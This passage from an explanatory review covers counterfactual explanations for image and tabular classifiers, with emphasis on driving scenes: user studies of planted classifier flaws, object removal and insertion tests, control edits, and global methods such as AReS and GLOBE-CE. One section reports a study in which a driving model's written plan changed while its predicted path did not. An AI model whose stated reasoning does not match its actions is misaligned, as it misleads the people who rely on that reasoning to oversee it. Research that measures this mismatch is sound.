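C-VCE works on faces, and the paper reports no test on street scenes, where the same effect would be more worrying. People walking on a motorway and lorries lying on their sides are rare in ordinary driving footage, but a safety engineer would particularly want to know how the classifier responds to them. A generator that suppresses rare scenes would produce better-looking explanations but leave these cases out.

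### What people learned from OCTET's pictures

A change that the generator can draw is useful only if people notice it. Zemni and colleagues tested this with a deliberately flawed classifier. It predicted whether the car could turn right, which should have depended only on obstacles on the right, but other cars on the left side of the road could also affect its answer.

The researchers recruited volunteers who were familiar with deep learning and randomly assigned them to two groups of 20. Everyone saw 16 street photographs with the classifier's outputs, and one group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for each. Both groups then predicted the classifier's output for 12 new photographs without counterfactuals. The study had five versions with different photographs, so that the results would depend less on particular pictures.

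They also chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, with equal numbers of each kind of error and each kind of correct answer. A person who judged every scene correctly would therefore match the classifier exactly half the time, so ordinary driving knowledge doesn't help with the prediction task. On average, the control group matched the classifier on 6.3 of 12 photographs (52.5 per cent), and the group with counterfactuals matched it on 8.4 (70 per cent). If the counterfactuals had no effect, a difference this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.0028).

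The participants then described in their own words how the classifier behaved and whether they had found a problem. The researchers counted the people who used the word "left" and found 13 out of 20 (65 per cent) in the group with counterfactuals and none in the control group. One participant suggested a cause, asking whether the developers had mirrored the training pictures without changing the labels.

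The 13-to-0 difference is strong evidence that the pictures helped. The control group saw the same photographs and outputs, and mostly wrote about yellow lines and cars on the right. However, the counterfactual group also saw twice as many pictures with known outputs. Giving the control group 16 more ordinary photographs would have shown how much of the benefit came from the edits and how much from having more examples.

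The 65 per cent figure may be somewhat too high. One of the 13 people counted listed vehicles "on the right or on the left" among the influences on the decision, but when asked about problems wrote only that the classifier ignored the space on the right. The other seven never mentioned the left. One of them had worked out that double yellow lines prevented a right turn, but could not understand why the classifier so often ruled one out when there was no double line and the right lane looked clear.

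Zemni and colleagues conclude that people may not find information even when the pictures contain it. They use this to criticize automated tests of bias detection, which check the pictures without involving people. The same problem affects attempts to achieve completeness by generating more pictures, since a third of these participants missed a flaw after studying 16 explanations. The *GIFT* method of Zablocki and colleagues later found the same planted flaw automatically.

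The planted flaw also suited OCTET because it concerned the positions of cars, which OCTET can move. STEEX could not have put a car on the left of a street that had none. If the flaw had involved something OCTET had no blob for, the counterfactuals could not have shown it.

### Searches that a person directs

STEEX and OCTET both let users look beyond the first counterfactual. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) makes this central to its method and treats the lack of a region constraint in earlier work as a fundamental flaw. In its opening example, a classifier correctly identifies a bird as a jay. Allowing changes in one region and then in another gives two different explanations of what would make the classifier label it a bulbul. Users can draw the region by hand or have it selected automatically.

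Directed searches reveal additional changes only in the parts of a scene that someone thinks to search. When Jacob and colleagues allowed STEEX to change only the buildings, they found that green or red gleams on the façades could flip the output to "move forward" or "stop". Few people would expect a driving classifier to depend on the buildings, and a tester who examined only lights, cars and road markings would not have run that search.

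The user only has to choose where to look, though, and doesn't have to guess the change itself. Jacob and colleagues chose the buildings, and the search found the gleams. Zemni and colleagues chose the absent cars, and the search lit their brake lights. A hunch about where to look can therefore lead to a change that nobody had suspected. C-VCE requires the user to name the attribute in advance, which leaves the search much less room to find an unexpected change.

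With OCTET, a program could target each of the 40 blobs in turn, which would cover single objects without relying on anyone's hunch. Inversion takes about 24 seconds and is needed only once per photograph, while each search takes about 4 seconds. Searching all 40 blobs would take under three minutes, or about eight minutes if the program searched each one for style, for position and for both. Searching all 780 pairs of blobs would take a little under an hour. Zemni and colleagues don't report such a sweep, and it would still miss ways to change the output that involve three or more blobs or anything the blobs can't represent.

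### Testing every object in turn

Several 2026 studies go through the objects in a scene one by one, with simpler edits than OCTET's. *What Do They See?* (2026) takes 210 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, and removes each detected object separately from the front-camera picture. An image editor fills the gap with plausible background (inpainting). This produced 3,062 pairs of pictures, about 15 per scene. The model under test, Alpamayo 1, predicts a path for the car, and the study ranks the objects by how far the path shifts when each is removed.

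Removal can test an object without a user having to suspect it first, which is a real advance on directed search. But it covers only part of what OCTET could vary. It doesn't show what would happen if a car were closer or a light had a different colour, and it never tests an object that the detector overlooks. A path can also shift by any amount, so somebody has to choose how large a shift counts as a different decision before anyone can draw conclusions about routes from the results.

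Removing one object at a time also fails when either of two objects is enough to produce the decision. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a car that wants to turn left at a junction where two other vehicles each force it to stop. Removing either vehicle leaves the other in place, so both appear irrelevant. The study instead starts from an empty road and adds each vehicle separately, which shows that either one makes the car stop. Because it represents vehicles as simple boxes, it can add them without painting them into a photograph.

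Starting from an empty road has the opposite weakness. Two vans on opposite sides of a narrow street might each leave enough room to pass but block the road together. A tester who added just one van to the empty street would see no effect, but would find it by removing either van from the full scene. Using both methods would catch more than using either alone, but could still miss combinations of three or more objects.

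*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) takes its hypotheses from the reasoning that driving models write out before predicting a manoeuvre. The study removes the object described as important in that reasoning. This can expose a stated reason that had no effect on the driving, but it won't find an influence that isn't mentioned there.

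All edits to photographs still depend on an image generator. *CrimEdit* (2025) notes that general inpainting models often put random objects into the gap left by a removed object. A path may then shift because of the new object rather than the missing one. Newer editors learn from pairs of pictures with and without an object, which also helps them remove the object's visual side effects. CrimEdit can remove, insert and move objects, so the range of edits has widened considerably since BlobGAN. However, it does not search for changes that flip a classifier's output.

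Some researchers avoid image generators altogether. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) uses CARLA, a driving simulator in which a program can delete one object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The driving model it tests, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of objects instead of a picture, so there is no image to invert and no gap to fill in. The approach can't be applied to a street photograph unless someone has built a matching simulation.

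*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) instead edits the numbers that a classifier computes internally for each patch of a picture. In a photograph that the classifier labelled "driveway" with 69 per cent confidence, replacing the numbers for the road with those for a building changed the label to "apartment building", though with only 22 per cent confidence. Replacing the building with an aeroplane gave "runway" with 57 per cent confidence. This method has no image generator that could exclude a change, but it also produces no edited picture to look at, and the altered numbers may not correspond to any scene a camera could photograph.

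## Why inserting a new object is hard

Adding a pedestrian is harder than recolouring a light or moving a car because the search starts with an empty patch of road instead of an object that the classifier can already detect. The search usually has to produce most of a figure before the output changes. A better image generator removes only some of the obstacles to adding an object.

### Why the search seldom gets started

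An object is either in the scene or not. BlobGAN, the generator inside OCTET, bridges the gap by giving each blob an opacity that can rise smoothly from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). At a point u in the picture, the opacity is

o(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(d(u) − s))

where s is the blob's size number and d(u) measures how far u lies from the blob's centre. At the centre, d is 0, so the opacity depends only on s. Its slope there, meaning how fast the opacity rises as s grows, is o(1 − o). This slope is largest when the blob is half visible and almost vanishes when the blob does.

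OCTET's distance term adds the same penalty for every unit of change in s. If λ is 0.1, each unit adds a penalty of 0.1, and a step is worthwhile only if it lowers the decision loss by more than the penalty it adds. The last column below shows how much the decision loss would have to fall per unit of opacity for a step to be worthwhile.

| Size number s | Opacity at the centre | Slope | Fall in decision loss needed |
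|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 15 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 2,200 |

Suppose an absent pedestrian has s = −5, and raising s to 2 would lower the decision loss steadily from 4.61 to 0.11, or by about 5 per unit of opacity. At the start, the loss would have to fall by 15 per unit to offset the distance penalty. The search therefore leaves the pedestrian invisible, although the full insertion would add only 0.7 in distance and lower the total by 3.8. Only above about s = −3.9 would each further step reduce the loss by more than it adds in distance. Optimisers that enlarge small gradients don't solve this, because the penalty pulls the blob back after each step.

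BlobGAN multiplies the style vector by the opacity when it paints the blob, so at s = −5 the gradient for the style is also less than a hundredth of what it would be for a solid blob. This gives the search almost no information about whether the invisible object should become a pedestrian or a lorry. If another blob with an opacity of 0.9 lies in front, such as one for the road surface, it cuts both gradients by another factor of ten.

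Inserting a new object is hard but possible. OCTET added a second vehicle when Zemni and colleagues targeted absent car blobs, but a person had already chosen the kind of object and roughly where it would go.

Distance measures that compare pixels also treat insertion as a large change. If the average pixel changes by the same amount in both edits, adding a pedestrian that covers 6,500 pixels gives a distance about 180 times as large as recolouring a lamp that covers 36. Measuring distance in the numbers that describe each blob reduces that difference, but an absent blob may still need a new size, place and style all at once.

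Many diffusion methods meet a further problem because they start from a lightly noised copy of the query image. The noised picture is

x′ = αx + σε

where x is the original, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α² + σ² = 1. Take α and σ both equal to 0.71, and suppose that a pedestrian's dark coat would differ from pale tarmac by 0.5 in brightness. After scaling by α, the difference is 0.35, so noise of 0.71 hides it in any single pixel. But averaging over a patch of 1,600 pixels shrinks the noise forty-fold, to about 0.018. The difference is now twenty times the noise, and the picture still shows clearly that the patch is empty road. A generator that removes the noise will tend to redraw empty road there.

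α would have to drop to about 0.05 to hide that the patch is empty, and that would erase nearly everything else in the scene. TIME's results fit this. It went further back towards noise and did add objects to streets, but it redrew most of the picture in the process. Inpainting avoids this by applying heavy noise inside one region only, but a person or an algorithm has to choose that region.

### Choosing what to add and where

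An object already in a photograph has a kind, position, size and direction, but all four must be chosen for a new object. Position and size can vary smoothly, although the classifier may give no useful signal while the object is far from the road. The kind of object can't vary smoothly, because the classifier hasn't learned to recognise anything halfway between a pedestrian and a lorry.

A program can try removals one by one because a scene with N objects has N single removals, or 2ᴺ − 1 removals if several objects can be removed at once. With 15 objects, there are 15 single removals and 105 removals of a pair. Additions have no such limit. A program could try them one by one only after someone chose a list of object kinds and a grid of positions, and the number of additions would then depend more on those choices than on the scene.

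Even a coarse search has many possible insertions to try. Ten kinds of object, 100 places and eight directions give 8,000 single insertions, if perspective fixes each object's size. At ten seconds per picture, trying them all on one photograph takes about 22 hours. There are also about 32 million pairs of insertions. The search still includes only one pedestrian, in one coat and one posture. If a fallen ladder is not among the ten kinds, the program will never show how the classifier responds to one.

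### Making the object fit the scene

An object affects more of a picture than the pixels it covers. It casts a shadow, is reflected in windows and wet tarmac, and hides whatever is behind it. *ObjectDrop* (Winter, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a photograph as the result of a physical process that takes an object and a scene as inputs. To insert an object correctly, you would have to rerun that process with the new object and the same scene. That requires perfect knowledge of both, which a photograph doesn't provide.

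Even removing an object is hard with ordinary inpainting. If the mask covers only a car, the car's shadow remains, and the most probable fill beside it is another car. If the mask also covers everything the car affects, the model loses much of the real scene and has to generate a replacement.

Winter and colleagues instead had professional photographers set a camera on a tripod, photograph a scene, remove one object and photograph the scene again. They used 2,500 such pairs to train a diffusion model to remove objects along with their shadows and reflections. The model could also remove buildings and other things that the photographers could not have moved.

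The same 2,500 pairs were not enough for insertion. Winter and colleagues suspect that drawing a shadow is harder than erasing one. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible. The image already shows where an existing shadow falls and often what lies under it. To draw a new shadow, the model has to infer the direction of the light and the shape of the ground.

They therefore used the removal model to create training data for insertion. They selected 700,000 images with suitable objects from a set of 14 million, removed the object from each, and discarded about half because the object had no significant effect on its surroundings. For the remaining 350,000, they pasted the cut-out object back into the emptied scene without its shadow or reflection. They trained a second model to turn these composites into the original photographs, then refined it on the 2,500 real pairs.

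On a held-out test set, training with the manufactured data reduced the LPIPS distance between ObjectDrop's output and the true photograph from 0.066 to 0.057. The model trained only on the small dataset was therefore weaker, but it still beat AnyDoor, an earlier inserter, which scored 0.095. In both versions, the user supplies the object and its position, so ObjectDrop helps draw an insertion but doesn't help choose what to insert or where.

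Street scenes also have strong patterns in where objects appear. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (Buburuzan, 2025) presents MObI, which inserts an object into the camera image and laser scan of a driving scene together. The user provides a reference image of the object and a three-dimensional box that sets its position, size and direction.

MObI has trouble when the requested place conflicts with the surroundings. A truck on a pavement, for example, may come out implausible. MObI can also override the box, for example by turning a car to match the lane instead. Given a horse as the reference, a version trained only on pedestrians and cars drew a brown car. Buburuzan calls the overriding rare but gives no rates, and the evidence in this bachelor's dissertation is selected examples. Still, as Buburuzan also points out, these failures affect the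 scenes that a safety engineer most wants to test.

An image that doesn't match the instruction can do more harm than one that looks bad. Suppose a tester asks for a car standing across the lane but gets one driving along it, and the model's output doesn't change. Unless the tester notices the mismatch, they will record the result as evidence about a blocked lane.

Image editors such as CrimEdit are improving quickly and may well solve the problem of shadows, but a tester would still have to decide which of 8,000 insertions to try.

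### Why recent driving studies remove objects

Two of the 2026 driving studies run their tests by removing objects. *What Do They See?* used the most crowded frame of each recording, which had 6 to 32 detected objects, and ran its driving model three times with different random seeds. The predicted path shifted by these average distances when an object was removed.

| Object removed | Number of cases | Average shift of the path (m) |
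|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 |

Traffic lights had a large effect for their size. Among the 119 lights whose colour the study could determine, removing a red one shifted the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. These averages seem sensible, but the rankings within single scenes were unstable. Only 39.7 per cent of top-three objects stayed in the top three across the runs, and 5.7 per cent of all objects kept their exact rank.

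The study attributes this partly to overlapping cues, such as a pedestrian on the crossing and two red lights, which can hide the effect of removing any one of them. Random variation in the predicted paths could also change the ranking. In either case, the averages for whole classes are more reliable than the claim that a particular object mattered most in a given street.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* checked its edits more carefully. Five people rated the output of three removal tools for realism, completeness and damage to the rest of the picture. ObjectClear, which also erases an object's shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the other two. The researchers then discarded every edit that still showed traces of the removed object, such as the red glow of a car's tail lights.

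Between 104 and 164 objects were removed for each of three driving models, and afterwards no model's written reasoning treated a removed object as still present. But the predicted path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its predicted path stayed almost the same.

Removing objects can test whether a hazard in the scene affects the driving, but it shows much less about hazards that are absent. On the toy street where only the car ahead is close, the output stays Go when that car is removed. All three ways to change the output to Stop involve turning something on or adding something, so no removal reveals any of them. An engineer who worries that a car will drive on when somebody steps into the road has to add a pedestrian to the scene.

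A tester can partly avoid the difficulty of inserting an object by removing one from a real photograph and treating the edit in reverse. If a photograph of a street with a pedestrian gives Stop, and the same street with the pedestrian removed gives Go, then adding that pedestrian to the emptied street changes the output from Go to Stop. The pedestrian and the shadow look right because they come from the original photograph, which is also why removals made good training data for ObjectDrop. But this shows a way to change the output for the emptied street, not for the street the tester wanted to explain, and it covers only objects in places where somebody has photographed them.

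### Borrowed patches, missing evidence and planned edits

Copying features from a real photograph of the other class avoids having to build an object gradually from nothing. Goyal and colleagues divide the classifier's internal description of each picture into a grid of cells, 7 by 7 for their bird photographs. They try replacing each cell of the query image with each cell of the other photograph, which takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials, and keep the replacement that most raises the probability of the target class. They repeat this until the output changes.

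The procedure can make true insertions, at least on a small scale. In one test with handwritten digits, it replaced a piece of empty background with a pen stroke, which made the digit look more like a 4. It used the classifier's score to choose both the stroke and its location, so nobody had to guess what was missing. None of the other approaches to insertion discussed here relies on the classifier as much.

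The search can only copy from what the second photograph contains. Using other photographs helps only to a limited extent. When Goyal and colleagues changed the second bird but kept its species, the best place to edit was the same 78 per cent of the time. Objects that span several cells are also hard to insert, because the search copies one cell at a time and may never copy the first part of a pedestrian. Even changing the prediction from one bird species to another took 5.3 replacements on average when the species were similar and 7.4 when the second was chosen at random.

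The edits also exist only in the classifier's internal numbers. The paper's composite pictures are illustrations, and nobody has shown that a real photograph could produce those numbers.

*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) let the search copy from several photographs and added a preference for replacing a part with the same part, such as a beak with a beak. With both changes, the average number of replacements on the same kind of bird photographs fell from 5.5 to 3.9. The extra photographs caused the drop, since the average was 3.5 with them alone and rose to 6.8 with the preference alone. The preference did make the explanations easier to follow, and people who used them to learn to tell species apart scored higher on a later test.

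For adding objects to streets, the preference would probably be a handicap. The search maximises

log(probability of the target class) + 0.4 × log(match)

where the match between two cells grows in proportion to exp(similarity/0.1). Suppose that a cell of empty crossing has a similarity of 0.9 to another piece of road and 0.3 to a pedestrian. The pedestrian's log match is then lower by 6, which costs it 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 in the total. To win, it would have to make the target class about eleven times as probable as the piece of road does. It might not even get that far, because to save time the method passes only the 10 per cent most similar pairs of cells to the classifier. These similarities are invented and Vandenhende and colleagues tested no streets, but a rule that prefers like for like has to work against replacing road with a person.

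An explanation in words avoids the problem of drawing the new object. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that produces sentences such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." The system collects phrases from descriptions of the species being ruled out, checks which of them don't apply to the photograph, and negates one of those. With the better of two checkers, 7.4 per cent of the sentences denied something that people had described in the photograph, compared with 16.3 per cent when the system picked phrases at random.

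Such a sentence can mention an absent lorry as easily as an absent hat, because no generator limits what it can mention. But the classifier is never tested on a bird with the missing feature, and Hendricks and colleagues say the text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. For a street scene, a system like this might write that the output isn't "stop" because there is no pedestrian, even if the classifier ignores pedestrians, so the explanation is a hypothesis that somebody still has to test.

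In 2025, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, in *V-CECE*, joined the naming of missing objects to an actual test. Their method works in five steps.

1. It looks for the picture in the target class whose listed objects are closest in meaning to those of the query image.
2. It calculates the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one list of objects into the other.
3. A vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text, chooses the next edit and a sensible place for any new object.
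4. An inpainting model carries out the edit.
5. The classifier judges the new picture, and the process stops if the output has changed. Otherwise it returns to the third step.

This solves several problems, because the object arrives whole, a program chooses where to put it, and the user gets a readable list of edits. But the proposed edits come from a prior idea of what matters. The second step measures the size of each edit by its path length in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. Swapping a car for a truck takes a short path, while inserting an object takes the whole path to the top of the dictionary. So this method, too, penalizes insertion more heavily, for reasons unrelated to the classifier. An alternative ordering puts edits that recur across a whole class first, which gives the classifier's labels some influence.

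Spanos and colleagues argue that making every edit on the list is guaranteed to change the output, because the resulting picture has the same objects as one already in the target class. That guarantee would hold only if the output depended solely on what the list records, which doesn't include where a pedestrian is standing. On BDD100K, the success rate for two conventional image classifiers was between 84.8 and 88.9 per cent.

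Spanos and colleagues conclude from this shortfall that these classifiers don't reason in human concepts. Badly drawn objects might explain part of the shortfall, since image quality fell sharply as the number of edits grew. As with TIME, a successful result can also contain unnecessary changes, which someone has to identify by undoing them.

A vision-language model would readily suggest a pedestrian as a reason to stop, but it is unlikely to suggest a red gleam on a façade, which STEEX found by following the classifier's gradient. Prior guesses make insertion manageable by leaving out most of the possibilities, but the omitted ones may include the faults an engineer is looking for.

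### Whether the object or the edit changed the output

Inserting a pedestrian into an image also adds a repainted patch, a border around it and perhaps a slight change of texture or light, any of which could be what flips the output. Spanos and colleagues describe this problem for an editor that adds a blob resembling a bus. A person sees a bus and concludes that buses matter, although the classifier's output may have changed only because of a shift in the pixels.

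Editors can also make unrequested changes. In one of Buburuzan's failure cases, MObI added a pedestrian while replacing another object. Copying every pixel outside the edited region from the original photograph prevents such changes there, but not inside the region, and it cuts off any shadow that should extend past the border.

The study of reasoning and action used human inspection to discard edits with noticeable artefacts, but a classifier can respond to patterns that no person can see. The study's text experiments had a stronger safeguard. When the researchers changed the meaning of a model's written reasoning, they also tried a paraphrase that kept the original meaning and subtracted its effect. They had no such neutral edit for the pictures. They compared the effect of removing an object with that of blanking the cameras, which gives a sense of scale but doesn't separate the effect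 of removing the object from that of repainting the picture.

*What Do They See?* also reports no edits of empty patches for comparison, though it argues that realistic inpainting lets one attribute changes in the path to the missing object. Removing larger objects tended to shift the path more, with a correlation of 0.25 between an object's area and the shift. This may be because large vehicles matter more to a driver, or because removing them means repainting more of the picture. The published figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

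A tester can separate them by making control edits in the same place with the same editor. In one control, the editor repaints the patch as empty road. In another, it inserts an object of similar size that should not affect the decision, such as an empty cardboard box at the kerb. Each picture has random flaws, so the tester needs several versions of each edit. Here are invented results for 20 versions.

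| Edit to the same patch | Pictures in which the output flips |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 18 of 20 |
| Cardboard box of similar size | 5 of 20 |
| Repainted empty road | 2 of 20 |

Repainting alone accounts for about two flips, and adding any object of that size accounts for about three more. The remaining 13 are evidence that the pedestrian itself affects the output. If the repainted road had flipped the output 17 times, the first row would be almost no evidence of a pedestrian's effect. Repeating the test with a different editor guards against flaws that all pictures from one editor share.

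If inserting a pedestrian doesn't change the output, the classifier may ignore pedestrians, or the inserted figure may be too poor to recognise. An independent object detector can help tell these cases apart. If the detector doesn't find a pedestrian, the test has failed and provides no evidence about the classifier.

For ordinary objects, the cleanest control is a pair of photographs taken with a camera on a tripod, as in ObjectDrop's training data. Photographs of a quiet crossing with and without a volunteer standing on it contain no editing artefacts, though the light may change between them. Nobody can arrange such a pair with an overturned lorry on a motorway, so in that case the tester has to rely on an edited picture, a simulator and the other controls.

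## Explanations that apply one change to many inputs

Editing and checking one photograph at a time is slow, so some researchers look for a single change that reverses the classifier's decision on many inputs, which they call a global counterfactual. It may be a rule such as "if the salary is below $50,000, raise it above $50,000", a fixed amount added to certain features, or a direction in which each input is moved until the decision changes. Logical definitions of a global reason require it to hold for every possible input, but these methods only require a change to work on most of a dataset.

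### Three measures in conflict

Researchers judge a list of such changes by how many changes it contains, what share of inputs it flips, and roughly how large the change is, on average, for those inputs. Improving one of these usually worsens another.

Suppose the toy classifier outputs Stop on five streets because the car ahead is close and has its brake lights on. The car is, in turn, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 metres too close, and we measure the size of an edit by how far it moves the car away.

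| Changes on the list | Streets flipped | Average cost (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the car 4 m | 80% | 4 |
| Move the car 10 m | 100% | 10 |
| Move it 4 m or 10 m | 100% | 5.2 |
| Five separate distances | 100% | 4 |
| Move it as far as each street needs | 100% | 4 |

The 4-metre move can be that short only because it fails on the most difficult street. A single fixed move that works on all five streets has to be 10 metres, because that street requires it. Allowing more distances lowers the average, but a list of five is as long as five local explanations. The last row avoids this trade-off by fixing only the direction of the change, which works because all five streets need the same kind of change. On a sixth street with a red light, moving the car any distance would not change the model's output.

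### Rules for groups of people

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, a method for decisions about loans and bail. AReS summarises what different groups of people would have to change to get a better outcome, and is meant to help check a model before anyone uses it.

1. It collects conditions that often occur together in the data, such as "male and aged 20 to 30".
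2. It combines them into three-part rules. One part names a group, another gives the current values of some features, and the last gives new values for the same features.
3. It scores possible lists of rules.
4. It searches for a high-scoring list within set limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, 10 groups and 7 conditions per rule.

The score to maximise is

λ₁(U₁ − wrong) + λ₂ · covered + λ₃(U₃ − feature cost) + λ₄(U₄ − size of change)

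Here "wrong" is the number of cases where following a rule fails to flip the output, and "covered" is the number of people to whom at least one rule applies. The feature cost reflects how hard the features are to change, and the constants U keep the terms from becoming negative.

Accuracy levelled off at about 10 to 15 rules, but it was not always high. On German Credit, a table of 1,000 loan applicants, the rules worked for 78 per cent of refused applicants when the model was a neural network but only 40 per cent when it was a random forest, a large set of decision trees.

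The rules helped people notice discrimination when the biased model was itself a list of rules in AReS's format. Rawal and Lakkaraju built such a model with a planted racial bias and ran a study with 21 participants. Of those who saw AReS rules, 90 per cent detected the bias, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw averages of individual explanations. When the biased model was a logistic regression, 88.9 per cent of each group detected the bias.

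### The curse of globality

In *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) call the difficulty of summarising a complex model quickly and reliably "the curse of globality". They reimplemented AReS and found that its three-part rules account for much of the computation. With n candidate conditions, there are up to n³ combinations to examine, or up to eight million for 200 conditions. In five minutes, their faster version reached accuracies that took the original 45 minutes on German Credit and more than 18 hours on HELOC, a larger set of credit applications.

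HELOC was harder because all its features are continuous, and AReS first has to divide each one into intervals. Wide intervals lead to unrealistic advice, but using many narrow ones makes the search take too long. AReS also picks its final list from a set of candidate rules, so if all the candidates together flip the model's output for only 25 per cent of people, the final list can't flip it for more.

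An incomplete search can also mislead an auditor. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) argue in *GLOBE-CE* that a fair comparison between groups requires finding the smallest changes that work for the largest possible share of each group. Suppose men and women would both get a loan with £2,000 more income, but the search finds this change for men and misses it for women, reporting a £5,000 increase instead. The explanation then shows a bias that the model doesn't have. A search that overstates the change needed by the favoured group can hide a real bias.

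### One direction with many lengths

GLOBE-CE, the method in the 2023 paper, fixes a direction δ and gives each input x its own multiplier k, so that the counterfactual is

x + kδ

In the experiments, Ley and colleagues sampled random directions of equal size and kept the one that flipped the most inputs. They then scaled that direction by a range of multipliers and recorded the smallest that flipped each input. To get several directions, they repeatedly added the one that flipped the most remaining inputs.

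Categories need separate treatment because there is no value halfway between a red and a green light. The method represents a category as a list with a single 1, adds kδ, and takes the largest entry as the new category. Suppose the entries stand for red, amber and green, and δ is (0, 0.5, 1). A red light starts as (1, 0, 0) and becomes (1, 0.5k, k), so it turns green once k exceeds 1. An amber light becomes (0, 1 + 0.5k, k) and turns green once k exceeds 2. Increasing k therefore adds rules, first "red becomes green" and then "amber becomes green". Ley and colleagues prove that this always happens, and that all the rules for one feature lead to the same new value, so one direction can never turn red into green on one street and green into red on another.

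For neural networks, the shares of inputs flipped were as follows.

| Data | AReS (%) | One scaled direction (%) | Three scaled directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 51 | 66 | 70 |
| German Credit | 73 | 85 | 90 |
| Default Credit | 7.2 | 98.5 | 100 |
| HELOC | 5.4 | 93 | 95 |

GLOBE-CE took under ten seconds in each case, while AReS took between 101 seconds and nearly three hours. A single direction flips almost as many inputs as three, since the two extra directions add at most five percentage points.

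Ley and colleagues also asked people to look for bias. In one test model, women faced a harder requirement than men for jobs and property, but most rejected women already met it and lacked only healthcare, which was easy to change. Most rejected men had healthcare and needed the more difficult change, so the changes men needed were harder on average. Of the eight people who saw AReS's rules, seven reported a bias in how hard the changes were, but none described it correctly. With GLOBE-CE, which also showed how many people each rule applied to, seven of eight described it correctly. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a correct list of changes can still mislead if it doesn't show how many inputs need each one.

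### Between one change and one per input

*Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) treats local and global counterfactuals as two ends of one scale. Its method keeps a list of directions and assigns each input one direction and its own multiplier. Using one direction for all inputs gives a global explanation, using one per input gives local explanations, and using a number in between gives explanations for groups of inputs.

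In the group setting, the search starts with as many directions as inputs and adjusts the directions, multipliers and assignments together. One penalty discourages splitting an input between directions, and another discourages using many groups. Another term keeps the counterfactuals close to realistic data, and a determinant like the one in DiCE discourages groups from having nearly the same direction.

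Most of the researchers' datasets were tables, but one, Digits, contains 64-pixel pictures of handwritten numbers. Their method changed the model's output for every picture in all three settings. The average distance was 17.1 with one shared direction, 16.4 with about three groups, and 11.4 with a separate direction for each picture, so sharing directions made the edits about 50% larger. GLOBE-CE didn't change the output for any of these pictures, perhaps because randomly sampled directions seldom turn one digit into another when there are 64 pixels to change.

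In one example, the method turned nines into zeros by adding and removing ink at fixed pixels, with a different amount of change for each of three groups. A shared pixel change works here because every digit fills the same small frame. Street photographs seldom have the same object at the same pixels, so a method for larger pictures needs to search for directions in a better space than pixels.

### A direction learned from one face

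*Global Counterfactual Directions* searches the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder, a generator that stores a picture's main content in a short code, typically 512 numbers, and its fine detail in a separate noise pattern. The method needs only the classifier's outputs and learns a direction from a single source picture.

1. It makes many small random changes to the source picture's code and generates a picture from each.
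2. It records the classifier's score for each picture and the LPIPS distance from the source.
3. It trains a small proxy network to predict both numbers from the code.
4. It calculates the gradient of the proxy's combined loss, which gives the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The researchers call this the g-direction.
5. For any other picture, it tries several step lengths along the same direction and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

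Calculating how the proxy's gradient itself changes gives further, mutually perpendicular directions, called h-directions.

Surprisingly, a direction learned around one face also flips the output for most other faces. On CelebA-HQ, one g-direction flipped the output for 96.0 per cent of faces for age and 97.5 per cent for smiles. On CelebA, the rates were 96.0 and 97.2 per cent. On CheXpert, a set of about 200,000 chest X-rays, the rate ranged from 74.7 per cent for lung lesions to 91.4 per cent for lung opacity.

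Moving the codes of different images in the same direction can still change the images in different ways. One age direction altered a woman's skin and mouth, but in two men it altered mainly the upper lip. The researchers found it difficult to name any single attribute that the direction changed in every face. The direction therefore specifies the edit precisely for the generator, but it doesn't show a person what the classifier responds to across the dataset.

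The h-directions add variety, although they flip the model's output on fewer pictures. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, the best three flipped it on 91.4, 78.1 and 72.7 per cent of pictures. Each altered the cheeks and mouth differently, so they may only show several ways to draw or remove a smile.

### StylEx and its ranked attributes

Three years earlier, *Explaining in Style* (2021) put more emphasis on changes that people could name. It presented StylEx, which trains a generator together with the classifier it has to explain. The generator takes the classifier's output as an input, and its training penalises redrawn pictures that the classifier scores differently from the originals. This encourages the generator to preserve the details that affect the decision.

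StylEx then searches the generator's style numbers, each of which tends to control one visible attribute. It raises and lowers each number for many pictures and calculates the average effect on the target class. It selects the number with the largest average effect, sets aside the pictures where that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

The researchers changed up to ten of the selected attributes in each of 1,000 random pictures and counted how many outputs flipped.

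| What the classifier judges | Trained with the classifier (%) | Ordinary generator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Perceived gender | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.2 | 58.2 |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7 | 18.9 |
| Cat or dog | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Retinal disease | 100 | 0 |

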